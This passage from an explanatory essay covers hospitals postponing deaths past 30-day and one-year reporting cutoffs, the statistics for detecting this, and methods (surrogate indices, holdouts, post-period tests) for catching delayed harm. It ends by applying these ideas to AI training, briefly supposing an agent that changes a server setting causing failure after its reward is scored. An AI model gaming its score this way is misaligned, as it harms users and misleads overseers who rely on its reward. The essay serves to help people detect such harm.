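h(t) = B + (A − B)·(τ − t)/(τ − 3) from day 3 to day τ, and h(t) = B afterward.

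The death rate on day 3 (A) was 0.92 per 1,000 patients per day. It leveled off at τ = 23.8 days (95 percent confidence interval 21.5 to 28.2) to a steady rate (B) of 0.19. For colon cancer patients with other severe illnesses, it leveled off at 38.7 days.

A researcher who extended the falling line from the first three weeks would predict that deaths stop around day 29. Every ordinary death after day 30 would then look like an excess. The researcher therefore needs to fit a curve that can bend, using data from both sides of the band.

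### Deaths after surgery around day 30

The main evidence of postponement after surgery comes from Maxwell, Wong and colleagues (2014), who examined 595,089 admissions for major heart surgery between 2005 and 2009 in a national sample of hospital records. They used joinpoint regression, which fits connected line segments to the daily hazard of death and estimates from the data where the trend changes. They found changes at day 6 (95 percent confidence interval 5 to 8) and day 30 (20 to 35). The first has an ordinary explanation, since patients who recover well go home and the sickest remain in hospital. Maxwell and colleagues found no clear medical reason for the change at day 30.

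A patient still in the hospital on day 30 had about a 1 percent chance of dying by day 31, compared with 0.63 to 0.81 percent on each day of the previous week, according to Medical Xpress' *Spike in postoperative cardiac surgery deaths may be linked to 30-day survival* (2014). The increase from day 30 to day 31 was about 35 percent, the largest change between any two days in the first 60. If the largest change were equally likely to fall on any day, the probability of it falling at the cutoff would be about 1 in 60.

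The jump is small, about 30 extra deaths out of 19,454 if 2 percent of the patients were still in the hospital on day 30. The confidence interval for the change in trend also includes days well before the cutoff, when postponement would reduce deaths. Maxwell says in *Treat the patient or the data point?* that "we have only proven the pattern", and he suspects that it comes from patients who spend weeks in intensive care.

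#### Did surgeons gain anything by waiting?

Clinicians have described postponement directly. The National Quality Forum, which reviews health care measures, had endorsed two measures of death after coronary bypass surgery, and in 2014 several clinicians appealed the endorsement. In letters, Aslakson, of Johns Hopkins, wrote that surgical staff had told palliative care colleagues to "not come until 30 days after surgery", and Schwarze, a surgeon, wrote that surgeons who worry about published results are more likely to refuse to withdraw life support before day 30.

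A survey by Schwarze and others that accompanied the appeal doesn't support that last claim. It asked 912 surgeons about an imaginary patient who has a stroke during surgery and asks a week later to stop life support. Sixty-three percent were unlikely to agree. Concern about performance measures was about equally common among surgeons who would withdraw support (25 percent) and those who would not (27 percent). Surgeons were less willing to withdraw it when their own error had caused the stroke (33 percent, compared with 41 percent). Surgeons may not admit to worrying about scores, and Schwarze also cites other research. But guilt and optimism can delay a death even when no score is involved, though they wouldn't explain a jump in deaths on day 31.

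One of the two bypass measures gave surgeons no reason to delay a death in the hospital until day 31. *Appeals on CABG Surgery Measures* (Winkler, Lyzenga and colleagues, 2015) says the Society of Thoracic Surgeons' measure counts every death before discharge, however late, plus deaths outside the hospital through day 30. CMS's measure stops at day 30, but it was still under appeal in January 2015, more than five years after the last operations in Maxwell and colleagues' data. Surgeons could have been responding to other 30-day measures or treating 30 days as an informal benchmark, but the incentive was still weaker than the jump at day 30 might suggest.

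#### Studies that found no jump

Hua and colleagues studied bypass patients in Massachusetts and New York, which publish 30-day death rates, and found no increase in deaths just after day 30. These states provide a better test than the whole country because surgeons there knew the public would see their results. The finding is evidence against widespread postponement of deaths past day 30 after bypass surgery in those two states.

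A much larger study, *Using a National Representative Sample* (Qiu, Freundlich and colleagues, 2019), provides weaker evidence. It examined 1,725,291 surgical admissions at 158 hospitals in 2010 and 2011. The researchers compared each hospital's daily death rates on days 26–30 with those on days 31–35 and found no significant increase at any hospital. Because they ran 158 tests, they required a P value of 0.00029 or less for significance.

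That threshold may have been impossible to reach. Qiu and colleagues used a rank test, which depends only on the order of the values. If each test compared five daily rates with five others, as their description suggests, the lowest possible two-sided P value would be about 0.008, which occurs when all five later rates exceed all five earlier ones, however large the jump. Also, at the rates Maxwell and colleagues found, a hospital with 100 patients still there on day 30 would have only about four deaths on average in the next five days, so a 35 percent increase would add one or two.

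Qiu and colleagues also looked at a survival curve for all the hospitals combined and saw no dramatic drop around day 30. A rise in one day's risk of death from 0.74 to 1 percent would be hard to see on a 60-day curve, especially one that combines heart surgery with every other kind. Their results therefore don't contradict Maxwell and colleagues' finding.

### Deaths after transplants around one year

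The one-year transplant standard gave programs a stronger reason to postpone deaths, because a program could lose its Medicare funding. The registry also records deaths after patients leave the hospital.

*Impact of the lung allocation score on survival beyond 1 year* (Maxwell, Levitt and colleagues, 2014) compared lung transplant recipients from 1995–2000, 2001–2005 and 2005–2010. Only in the last group did the hazard of death rise in month 13 (hazard ratio 1.44, 95 percent confidence interval 1.10 to 1.87) and month 14 (1.43, 1.09 to 1.87). One-year survival was about the same in that group (83.1 percent) as in the group before it (82.1 percent), but patients who lived past one year then did worse.

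In 2005, a new allocation system began sending more lungs to older, sicker patients. Sicker patients should die at higher rates both before and after the anniversary, so their condition alone doesn't easily explain a rise that starts in month 13. A rise that lasts two months fits better with less attentive care after the anniversary, or with a change in which patients the registry was still following, than with deaths postponed by a few days. CMS's standards date from 2007, so separating transplants before and after that year would test their effect more directly.

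A further study, reported in 2020, used national data on heart, liver and lung recipients. Deaths did not fall significantly just before day 365 or rise significantly in the following 14 days for any of the three organs. However, the adjusted hazard of death for lung recipients was higher over the 30 days after day 365 (hazard ratio 1.33, 95 percent confidence interval 1.03 to 1.72). There were 94 deaths (0.76 percent) in month 12 and 113 (1.14 percent) in month 13.

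Those percentages imply that about 12,400 patients were under observation in month 12 and only 9,900 in month 13. Deaths account for fewer than 100 of the 2,500 patients no longer under observation, so many records must have ended around the anniversary. The federally funded Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients (SRTR) notes in *For Transplant Center Professionals* that one-year follow-up is not yet available for the newest patients when it compiles its reports. If the registry learns of deaths sooner than it learns that other patients are still alive, the death rate will seem to rise after one year.

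If everyone who survived month 12 had remained under observation, 113 deaths would have been a death rate of about 0.9 percent. The increase from 94 to 113 deaths is also well within chance variation. The lung result is therefore a reason to examine individual programs but weak evidence that they postponed deaths.

*Mortality around the One-Year Survival Metric after Liver Transplantation* (Blebea, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2019) gives more detail on 67,245 liver recipients. Postponing deaths past the one-year mark should have reduced deaths on days 361–365, but the hazard of death was, if anything, higher than in the preceding two weeks (hazard ratio 1.23, 95 percent confidence interval 0.86 to 1.74). It was also somewhat higher in the 14 days after the anniversary (1.25, 0.99 to 1.59). Over 30 days the ratio was 1.05.

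They then repeated the test for programs whose results were poor enough to put them at risk of a federal review. These programs had the most to gain from postponing a death, and averaging them with all the others could hide any delays. They showed no rise in deaths in the 14 days after the anniversary (hazard ratio 0.73), but the confidence interval runs from 0.34 to 1.56, so the data don't rule out a 50% increase.

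### The Newark patients in national data

Recordings from Newark Beth Israel provide evidence of motive, which these statistics could not. ProPublica reports that, for at least four patients, doctors there appeared to tailor medical decisions to the survival rate. In one recording, the program's director said administrators had decided to "house this man indefinitely so that he doesn't become a mortality", referring to Darryl Young, the heart transplant patient who never woke up. The director also worried that another death could force the program into a federal improvement agreement costing $2 million.

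A second heart recipient came in for a routine biopsy two weeks before his anniversary, and the staff admitted him because of high pressure in his heart. Three people familiar with the case said the hospital kept him until the anniversary, even after he no longer had a medical reason to stay. The patient believed he was kept because of his blood pressure. A third patient, who had received a heart and a kidney, also stayed past his anniversary and went home the following Monday.

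None of these three patients would add to a jump in deaths just after day 365. The second and third left the hospital alive. Young was alive on the anniversary in September 2019 and died on September 12, 2022, according to ProPublica's later report. Only the lung recipient who died on day 366 would add to the jump, and a single death is undetectable among 113 in a month.

A statistician could not have found the practice in Newark's own records either, because the hospital transplanted only 15 or 16 lungs a year. At a death rate of about 1 percent a month, one lung recipient would be expected to die in month 13 roughly every seven years.

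The practice became known because staff members talked to a reporter and someone recorded the meetings. CMS then investigated and found that the program had placed patients in "immediate jeopardy", the agency's most serious level of violation. The hospital disputed some of the findings and said the investigators lacked the evidence and expertise to judge patient outcomes, but it carried out the corrective plans.

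Young's sister sued the hospital and members of his medical team for malpractice. She alleges that very low blood pressure during the transplant damaged his brain, that the hospital did not act on its own recommendations after another patient's kidneys failed the month before, and that nobody asked Young whether he had an advance directive. The defendants had not responded in court when ProPublica reported the suit, and the hospital declined to discuss details. A verdict would settle whether his care was negligent, but it might not show how much the survival rate influenced his treatment in the months after the transplant.

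### Missed harm and false jumps

Postponement can be hard to see in a national average, even when it occurs at hospitals with enough patients to detect it individually. Suppose one hospital in 20 behaves as in the worked example, where daily deaths rise from 12 to 30 across the cutoff, and the other 19 don't postpone deaths. If all are the same size, combined daily deaths rise by only about 5 percent. Testing the programs with the strongest incentive separately, as Blebea and colleagues did, reduces this problem but leaves fewer deaths to analyze.

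The test is also poor at detecting harm that develops slowly, because it doesn't produce a sudden change at the cutoff. *Validity and significance of 30‐day mortality rate as a quality indicator* examined cancer operations in a Japanese national database. Deaths within 30 days accounted for only 38.7 percent of surgery-related deaths after removal of the esophagus and 53.3 percent after one kind of colon surgery. Follow-up had to reach 120 to 150 days to capture 90 percent of surgery-related deaths. If a hospital caused more of these later deaths by neglecting patients from the third week on, the hazard could rise smoothly through day 30 and the test would not detect the neglect.

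Hospital records also miss deaths that occur after patients leave. The review *The impact of Public Reporting on clinical outcomes* describes research by Baker and others in which deaths in the hospital fell after results were published, while deaths soon after discharge rose for most conditions. If a hospital moved dying patients elsewhere before day 30, its own records would show no jump in deaths after that day.

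Discharges can also produce a jump even when nobody has postponed a death. Suppose 1,000 patients are in the hospital and 8 die each day. If 200 of the healthier ones leave on day 30 and 8 of the remaining 800 die the next day, the hazard rises from 0.8 to 1 percent. Billing rules can cause discharges to cluster like this, as they did at the payment threshold in long-term care hospitals. But to explain the whole jump in Maxwell and colleagues' surgical data, about a quarter of the patients still in the hospital would have to leave at once, and only 9 percent left on the threshold day.

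Rounded dates can also cause errors. If a clerk knows only that a patient died about a month after surgery, the clerk may record the death on day 30. Researchers can check for this by running the same test at round numbers that no score uses, such as day 60 after surgery or the second anniversary of a transplant. They can also check whether the jump moves when the cutoff does.

Hospitals may also postpone deaths past a calendar date, such as Newark's June 30 reporting date. A test centered on day 365 would miss these deaths. Researchers would have to count deaths by calendar date and look for a dip just before the reporting date and a jump just after it.

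### Changing the window

The simplest way to discourage hospitals from briefly postponing deaths is to remove the benefit of delay. The surgeons' society measure does this for patients who remain in the hospital by counting their deaths on any day. As described, though, it still gives hospitals a reason to transfer a dying patient to another facility, where a death on day 33 would not count.

A random cutoff would reduce the reward for briefly delaying a death. If CMS waited until outcomes were known and then drew each patient's cutoff at random from days 31 to 90, postponing a death by three days within that range would lower its chance of being counted by only 5 percentage points (3 in 60). With a known cutoff, the same delay can remove the death from the score entirely. CMS could create the same incentive without the noise of a lottery by giving deaths gradually less weight the later they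 occur in those 60 days.

An unannounced cutoff would work similarly until hospitals learned the date. Assigning different known cutoffs to different hospitals would be more useful for research. If deaths jumped after day 30 at hospitals scored on deaths through day 30, and after day 45 at hospitals scored on deaths through day 45, the score would be the most likely cause.

Publishing results for several windows also makes postponing deaths less rewarding. In a journal article attached to the appeal, Schwarze and two other surgeons proposed reporting deaths at 60 days and six months as well. A death delayed from day 29 to day 32 would then improve only the 30-day figure. Mittel, Kim and colleagues (2022) report in *Use of 90-day mortality does not change assessment of hospital quality* that a 90-day window makes no difference to how New York hospitals compare on bypass surgery. This suggests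 that few hospitals there gained an advantage by postponing deaths, though the result would be the same if all of them postponed deaths equally.

#### The transplant network's two periods

In 2022 the national transplant network replaced its one-year standard with two measures. One covers the first 90 days after a transplant, and the other covers day 91 to one year among patients whose transplants lasted past day 90. A program can't escape scrutiny by delaying a death from day 89 to day 92, because the death moves from the first measure to the second. The program might still benefit if it was close to the limit on the first measure and far from the limit on the second.

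The split leaves the incentive to delay a death past day 365 in place and may strengthen it. *An evaluation of the organ procurement and transplantation network's expanded post-transplant performance metrics* (Malamon, Ho and colleagues, 2023) gives the basic ratio as (observed events + 2)/(expected events + 2), where events are deaths or failed transplants. Suppose a program expects two events in the first 90 days and two in the rest of the year. One more death after day 90 would have raised its full-year ratio by 1/6 (0.17) under the old standard, but raises its ratio for the later period by 1/4 (0.25) under the new one.

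Malamon and colleagues object that day 90 is arbitrary and that splitting the year gives each program two chances of being flagged through bad luck. In spring 2022, 52 programs had a one-year ratio above 1.75. With the split, 70 exceeded that level in the first period and 30 in the second. The objection seems sound because each period contains fewer events, so chance affects it more.

They also object that one measure predicts the other with up to 94 percent accuracy, so programs could anticipate their results and change how they treat patients or report events. But that accuracy mostly reflects how rarely programs exceed the limit in either period. At the 1.75 level, only about 4 percent exceeded it in the first period and 2 percent in the second. If no program exceeded it in both, guessing that each program would be on the same side of the limit both times would be right 94 percent of the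 time.

Since March 2025, according to SRTR, the network has flagged an adult program when there is more than a 50 percent probability that its true ratio exceeds 2.25. The previous threshold was 1.75. The change reduces the number of programs under review and leaves fewer programs close enough to the threshold for one death to determine whether they are flagged. The network also reviews how often programs decline donated organs and how many patients die on their waiting lists, so a program that protects its survival rate by refusing difficult transplants may now be flagged on those measures instead.

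Patients can see survival figures for more time windows than the network uses in its reviews. SRTR's *Program-Specific Report* (2026) for the lung transplant program at NYU Langone Health covers survival at one month, 90 days, one year and three years. A death on day 366 counts in the three-year figure, but that figure isn't among the criteria that trigger a review.

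## Predicting late harm from early measurements

A three-year survival figure includes a death on day 366, which a one-year figure misses. But a transplant program that changed its care today would wait more than three years to see the full effect in the three-year figure, and it would treat every new patient the new way in the meantime. Researchers who want an answer sooner have to predict late outcomes from early ones, which is hardest when an optimizer is acting on the early outcomes.

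### The cost of waiting

Even a well-run randomized experiment needs many patients to detect a small rise in deaths. Suppose a share p₁ of one group dies and a share p₂ of the other. *Statistical primer* gives the number of patients needed in each group as

n = [1.96·√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842·√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p̄ is the average of p₁ and p₂. The constant 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 percent, and 0.842 gives the study an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

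Detecting a rise in one-year mortality from 30 to 32 percent takes about 8,400 patients per group, while detecting a rise from 30 to 30.5 percent takes about 132,000. Halving an effect quadruples the sample needed to detect it (*Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*), so a rise a quarter as large requires a study about 16 times as big.

The larger experiment would need 264,000 patients. Traditional Medicare had roughly 320,000 heart failure stays a year during the readmission penalty's early period, so enrollment would take about ten months even if every patient in the country took part. Follow-up would end a year after the last patient enrolled, and the researchers would still have to wait for complete death records. If the change raised mortality by half a percentage point, about 660 people in the treated group would have died because of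 it. If Medicare instead adopted the change everywhere without an experiment, the same increase would cause about 1,600 extra deaths a year, and a before-and-after comparison could easily miss them.

Online companies have the same problem on a shorter timescale. They test changes with A/B tests, which randomly show different versions of a product to different users. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and 4 universities. Large platforms run at least 10,000 A/B tests a year, and most last two weeks or less, although the companies care about results over quarters or years. Their methods for predicting long-term results from short tests are the most developed outside medicine.

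### When an early measurement can replace a late one

A *surrogate* is an early measurement that researchers use in place of a later outcome. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed that a test for a treatment's effect on the surrogate should also be a valid test for its effect on the outcome. His central condition, which *Informed decision‐making* sets out, is

λ(t | S, Z) = λ(t | S),

where λ is the hazard of the outcome at time t, S is the surrogate's history up to then, and Z is the treatment. In other words, once researchers know a patient's surrogate, knowing which treatment the patient received tells them nothing more about the risk.

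*Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint* turns this into four checks, which it applies to relapses in the first year of multiple sclerosis treatment as a surrogate for disability at two years. The treatment must improve the outcome, it must improve the surrogate, the two must be correlated, and the treatment's effect on the outcome must stop being statistically significant after adjustment for the surrogate. A small trial can pass the last check just because its estimates are imprecise. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease*, however, criticizes Prentice's condition as a very high and probably unrealistic standard. Three of the four checks also need the late outcome, so researchers can only validate a surrogate for treatments they have already followed to the end, and the next treatment may work differently.

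The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) is the best-known warning against judging a treatment by a surrogate alone. People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, and the drugs encainide and flecainide suppress those beats. CAST randomized only patients whose extra beats a drug could suppress, so the treatment had already succeeded on the surrogate before the comparison began. After an average of 10 months, 63 of 755 patients on the two drugs had died (8.3 percent), compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5 percent), according to Journal Watch. Deaths from abnormal heart rhythms, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, numbered 43 on the drugs and 16 on placebo.

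Watching for milder side effects would not have helped, because nonfatal problems such as fainting and heart failure were equally common in both groups. CAST detected the harm because the drugs raised mortality by so much, nearly five percentage points. By the formula, detecting a difference that large requires fewer than 400 patients per group, and CAST had about 750. If the drugs had raised mortality by half a point, the trial would almost certainly have missed it, and doctors would probably have kept prescribing them.

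As in CAST, an early measure improved while deaths rose in a case that *Heterogeneity of surrogate outcome measures used in critical care studies* describes. A drug for severe sepsis brought more patients out of shock within 72 hours but also raised mortality.

### The surrogate index

A single surrogate rarely captures everything a treatment does. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine many early measurements into one prediction. Their method needs two sets of data. The new experiment records each person's treatment and early measurements but ends before the late outcome. An older set of records has the early measurements and the late outcome, and it need not say who received which treatment. The researcher then

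1. uses the older records to estimate the average late outcome for people with each combination of early measurements S and background characteristics X, written μ(S, X);
2. calculates μ(S, X) for everyone in the new experiment; and
3. subtracts the control group's average prediction from the treated group's.

If μ is linear, this amounts to multiplying the treatment's effect on each early measurement by that measurement's weight in the older records and adding the products.

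The result equals the true long-term effect under three assumptions. First, treatment in the experiment must be as good as random given X. Second, Prentice's condition must hold for the early measurements taken together, which Athey and colleagues call *surrogacy*. Third, people with the same S and X must have the same average late outcome in the older records as in the experiment, which they call *comparability*. Researchers can guarantee the first by randomizing, but they cannot test the other two with the data the method uses.

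Athey and colleagues tried the index on a California job-training program from the 1980s. Researchers had followed its participants for nine years. In Riverside, the program raised the share of people employed in an average quarter by 6.4 percentage points over the nine years (standard error 1.2). Athey and colleagues hid Riverside's late results, learned the weights from 13,725 people at three other sites, and tested how many quarters of early data the index needed.

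| Early data used | Average effect so far | Index prediction for nine years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 quarter | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 3 quarters | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 quarters | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 quarters | 10.8 | 6.5 |

Riverside pushed people to take any job quickly, so the early effect was large and then faded. The index accounted for the fading and came close to the true effect with six quarters of data. With only three quarters of data, it would have underestimated the effect by a third, and nobody would have known that six were enough without the nine-year results. Those six quarters were also part of the 36-quarter outcome, which makes the prediction a little easier.

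The standard error of the six-quarter prediction is 0.6 points, half that of the nine-year result. Sigerson and colleagues warn that this kind of precision can mislead, because the margin of error does not account for the chance that the assumptions are wrong. The test was also favorable because the index had not been invented yet, so Riverside's staff could not have tried to raise it.

### How an optimizer breaks the index

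In an invented example, older records show that 9 percent of patients who see a doctor within 14 days of discharge die within 90 days, compared with 13 percent of those who don't. A payer starts to reward early visits, and a hospital raises the share of patients who have one from 50 to 80 percent. The index predicts 1.2 fewer deaths per 100 patients. But the hospital added these visits through five-minute video calls, mostly to healthier patients, and staffed the calls with nurses who used to visit the sickest patients at home.

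Deaths could rise while the index falls, because neither comparability nor surrogacy holds. In the older records, "visit" did not mean a five-minute call, so the data aren't comparable. Surrogacy fails because losing the home visits affects survival in a way that the visit count doesn't measure.

Athey and colleagues derive how far off the index will be when comparability holds and surrogacy doesn't:

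true effect − index estimate = E[D(S, X) · ρ(S, X)(1 − ρ(S, X)) / (ρ(X)(1 − ρ(X)))].

Here D(S, X) is the difference in late outcomes between treated and untreated people whose early measurements match, ρ(X) is the probability of treatment, and ρ(S, X) is that probability given the early measurements. If a coin flip determines treatment and the early measurements look the same in both groups, both probabilities are one half, so the fraction equals 1 and the index misses the entire effect. For example, if a change adds two deaths per 100 patients on day 200 but affects no early measurement, the index predicts an effect of zero.

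Athey and colleagues give the example of predicting purchases from clicks on an advertisement. In records of informative advertisements, people who click are interested in the product. A clickbait advertisement raises clicks without raising interest, so a prediction based on those records goes up but sales don't. A participant in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop called this kind of problem "metric gaming". If activity on day 7 has predicted activity on day 60 in past experiments, a team can break that relationship by sending every user a notification every seven days.

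Adding measurements helps. For example, a company that also records time on the site can easily recognize someone who clicks and leaves at once. But each added measurement covers only the channels somebody thought of, and if the company rewards that measurement too, the optimizer can gain reward by getting around it.

The index can even get the direction of an effect wrong when nobody is gaming it. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes a service whose new feature delights loyal subscribers but slightly annoys those who are close to cancelling. Suppose 90 loyal subscribers use the service for 10 more minutes a day, and 10 who are close to cancelling use it for 5 fewer. Average use rises by 8.5 minutes, but cancellations also rise. Statisticians call this the *surrogate paradox*. The equivalent for a hospital would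 be a program that slightly improves the health of patients who are already well but makes frail patients a little weaker.

### Unstable discharges as a surrogate

The RAND study of prospective payment contains everything needed for a simple index with one early measurement, whether a patient left the hospital unstable. Multiplying the 3-point rise in unstable discharges by the gap in 90-day deaths that Draper and colleagues found between unstable and stable patients gives a prediction of

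0.03 × (16 − 10) = 0.18 percentage points more deaths,

or about 2 per 1,000 patients. Overall mortality in fact fell, by 0.6 points at 180 days after admission.

The index did not include the quality of treatment before discharge. Hospitals were treating heart attacks, strokes and heart failure better, and a patient who survives because of better treatment may still go home unstable. An index that also included treatment quality would have predicted a smaller rise in deaths, or a fall.

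It may also have overestimated the harm that instability causes. If half of the six-point gap existed only because unstable patients were sicker to begin with, the prediction drops to 0.09 points.

The fall in mortality doesn't rule out the predicted harm, because better medicine could have outweighed it. To detect a change of 0.18 percentage points from a 90-day mortality near 11 percent, a study would need about 470,000 patients in each period. The RAND study had about 8,400. The surrogate was more sensitive than the death count here, and the researchers sensibly recommended checking more systematically whether patients were ready to leave.

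The choice of early measurement also depends on the kind of harm. Measuring instability at discharge would detect patients sent home too soon but could easily miss a slow loss of nurses, which preceded the later deaths at hospitals with large payment cuts. A payer worried about both problems would also have to track staffing.

### Learning from past experiments

A company that has run many long experiments can use them, rather than data on individual users, to learn how early effects turn into late ones. Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Many Hands Make Light Work*, do this with 196 experiments at the delivery company DoorDash. To predict a new experiment's effect on day 55, they find the past experiments whose daily effects over the first 20 days were most similar to the new one's, and fit a regression on those.

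They report clear violations of surrogacy and comparability in the DoorDash data, which is a reason to distrust an ordinary surrogate index there. The effects of experiments varied less from day to day than the underlying sales figures, so they were easier to extrapolate. Their method can work even when each user's early behavior doesn't explain the whole late effect, but the new experiment must resemble the old ones, and a new exploit can resemble them only superficially. If product changes followed by 20 days of rising orders have usually been good, the method will match an exploit that produces the same 20-day pattern to those good changes.

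Sigerson and colleagues point out that early and late effects will appear related across experiments even when nobody received any treatment. Chance differences between two groups of users persist, so a group that happens to look good in the first week also tends to look good in the eighth. One remedy is to split each experiment's users at random and measure the early effect in one half and the late effect in the other.

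Most of the workshop participants thought early results rarely point the wrong way. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Sigerson and colleagues, 2023) reports that in 95 percent of 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months. It concludes that the benefit of testing more ideas outweighs the occasional error. That seems right for a streaming service, where a mistaken launch loses some subscribers and the company can undo it, but it doesn't apply when errors cause deaths. Two months is also a short time to wait for slow harm, and platforms usually stop experiments whose early results look bad, so their long experiments are a biased sample.

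Reversals were more common in the exceptions that the participants listed, which were changes to content quality, games that squeeze more money out of players, and some pricing tests. In the first two, the company gains now by using up something it will need later, such as users' trust or patience.

### Combining short experiments with older records

Other recent methods keep individual data and relax the assumptions. *Long-Term Quantile Treatment Effects with Combined Experimental and Observational Data* (2026) uses older records that show who received the treatment. Because these records include treated people whose late outcomes are known, the method allows the treatment to affect the late outcome in ways that the early measurements miss. It uses the early measurements to correct for pre-existing differences between the treated and untreated people in the records. The paper also estimates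 effects at particular points of the outcome distribution, such as the worst-off tenth, which can reveal serious harm to a few people even if the average hardly changes.

That correction fails if the early measurement is too crude. In *What Should an Experiment Measure?*, Kawato (2026) asks what a short experiment should record to make up for this. Suppose hospital records contain a nurse's three-level rating of each patient at discharge, whether the patient left early, and survival to one year. Doctors choose whom to send home early partly by how strong a patient seems, which the rating captures only roughly. Applied to this case, Kawato's answer is to randomize early discharge for a short time and record both the same three-level rating and a detailed bedside assessment that captures what doctors were responding to. Combining the experiment, which links the rating to the assessment, with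 the older records, which link the rating to survival, gives the long-term effect, even though no patient has both a detailed assessment and a one-year outcome.

The detailed assessment can't have more categories than the rating, because otherwise the equations have more than one solution. Once the assessment is known, the rating must also give no further information about who left early or who survives. Random errors in the rating satisfy this condition, but a hospital would violate it by inflating the ratings of patients it wanted to discharge. Kawato tested the method on a job-training experiment and found it less biased than two alternatives, but he built the selection of participants into the data himself, so the test shows that the method works when its main condition holds.

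*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) addresses hidden differences between people in the setting of the ordinary surrogate index, where the older records don't show treatment. Methods that need treated people in the older records have a gap when used to detect reward hacking, because those records don't include an exploit that an optimizer found last month.

### Holdouts

A *holdout* is a randomly chosen group that a company or payer keeps off a change after everyone else has received it. The company or payer can then measure the late outcome directly without delaying the launch. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Collis) used a holdout for a nine-year study of advertising. It reports that Facebook keeps a group of users off all the changes it tests, which lets the company measure their combined effect over time.

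Sigerson and colleagues describe another Facebook holdout, in which a random group of users saw a feed ranked without some quality checks, mainly those against clickbait and pages stuffed with advertisements. After one month these users were more active than others by most measures and saw about 0.4 percent more posts. Those results would have supported removing the checks, but after two years the users were less active than others.

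The music service Pandora ran the largest published experiment of this kind. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes how the experiment assigned almost 35 million listeners to nine groups that heard different amounts of advertising for 21 months. Listeners were three times as sensitive to advertising in the long run as in the short run. Sigerson and colleagues add that effects after one year could be more than double those at two months. When researchers tried to recover the experimental result from ordinary listening records, a range of standard methods produced biased estimates, sometimes in the wrong direction.

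A holdout on many changes can't identify which of them did the damage, and it misses harm that also reaches the holdout group. For example, if a hospital moves nurses from one ward to another, patients who are officially under the old rules lose those nurses too. People in the holdout may also get worse care, a risk that is easier to defend when it is unclear whether the change helps.

### The post-period test

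A long experiment measures the immediate effect of a change combined with its effect on people over time. Google advertising researchers Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) wanted to separate the two. In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, they explain that the lasting effects were small and that ordinary fluctuations in the immediate effect, from seasons or other updates, could obscure them.

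They solved this by adding a *post-period*. After the experiment ends, both groups get the same treatment, so any remaining difference must come from what they experienced before. Suppose one group sees twice as many advertisements for three months and at first clicks 30 percent more in total. Both groups then see the usual number, and the first group clicks 25 percent less than the other because its members have learned to ignore advertisements. If the two effects multiply, doubling the advertisements changes long-run clicks by a factor of 1.30 × 0.75 = 0.975, a loss of 2.5 percent.

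The drawback is that the answer comes only after the treatment stops. Hohnhold and colleagues therefore added a group that gets the new treatment for a single day, drawn afresh each day from people who otherwise have the old one. On any day, the long-exposed group and the one-day group see the same thing and differ only in their history, so the researchers can watch the lasting effect build up. For ten changes to Google's advertising, it grew quickly and then leveled off along a curve close to

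U(t) = U_final · (1 − e^(−kt)),

with the same rate k for all ten. Sigerson and colleagues report that changes to social media feeds can take about a month to reach half their final effect on how many people visit daily. On such a curve, a two-week test captures about 30 percent of the final effect and a three-month test almost 90 percent.

Because of these studies, Google cut the number of advertisements on its mobile search pages by about 50 percent over two years, and Hohnhold and colleagues say that both users and the business benefited. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) traces the lasting effects to the quality of the advertisements people had seen or clicked on. Each study took about three months, so even Google had few data points for building a model.

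A post-period detects a depleted reserve because the damage remains after the incentive is gone. Something similar happened by accident after the 1997 payment cuts. Congress restored much of the money and death rates diverged anyway, though the hospitals weren't randomly chosen and their payments never became equal. The test is poor at detecting harm that removes people from the data, because users who have quit and patients who have died can't be measured in the post-period. *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value in A/B Testing* (2026) therefore estimates both the effect on how many users stay and the effect on those who do. A hospital study would have to include deaths during treatment in its results.

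### Choosing among the tools

| Tool | Delay | Main cost | Harm it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-length experiment | Years | Very large groups | Harm after follow-up ends, and small effects |
| Surrogate index | Weeks or months | Older records with late outcomes | Harm through channels that nobody measured early |
| Forecast from past experiments | Weeks | A stock of long experiments | Harm from changes unlike earlier ones |
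| Short experiment with older records of the treatment | Weeks or months | Detailed early measurements | Harm from exploits too new for the records |
| Holdout | Months or years, after launch | Keeping some people off the change | Harm that also reaches the holdout group |
| Post-period test | Months | Suspending the change | Deaths and departures before the test, and harm that stops with the change |

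The fast tools fail when the optimizer does something new, which is when a warning matters most. The slow tools don't depend on how the harm comes about, but people suffer it while researchers wait for results. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nobody can validate an index without at least some long experiments. The two kinds of tool work well together, because a team can use an index to decide quickly whether to launch and a holdout to check whether the index was right. Keeping the index out of the score also helps, because it reduces the optimizer's incentive to influence the index.

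A holdout can be smaller than one of the two equal groups in an ordinary experiment. When the rest of the population is very large, chance variation in the comparison comes almost entirely from the holdout, which then needs about 4,100 patients to detect a rise in one-year mortality from 30 to 32 percent, or 66,000 to detect a rise to 30.5 percent. Testing a payment rule would require more patients, because Medicare would have to assign whole hospitals, and patients at the same hospital share nurses and practices. Medicare kept no holdout in 1983. If it had left a random tenth of hospitals on the old payment system for five years, researchers could have compared death rates under the two systems while medicine improved under both.

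## Catching delayed harm from AI systems

A company that trains an AI system can keep a holdout, which Medicare did not do in 1983, and it can record everything the system does. But it first has to work out when its measurement window closes, and most AI systems pass through several.

| Window | When the score becomes final | Harm that can follow |
|---|---|---|
| Training episode | The environment stops and a program calculates the reward | A server setting the agent changed causes a failure a week later |
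| Rater's judgment | Someone reads two answers and picks the better one | The user follows the advice and regrets it |
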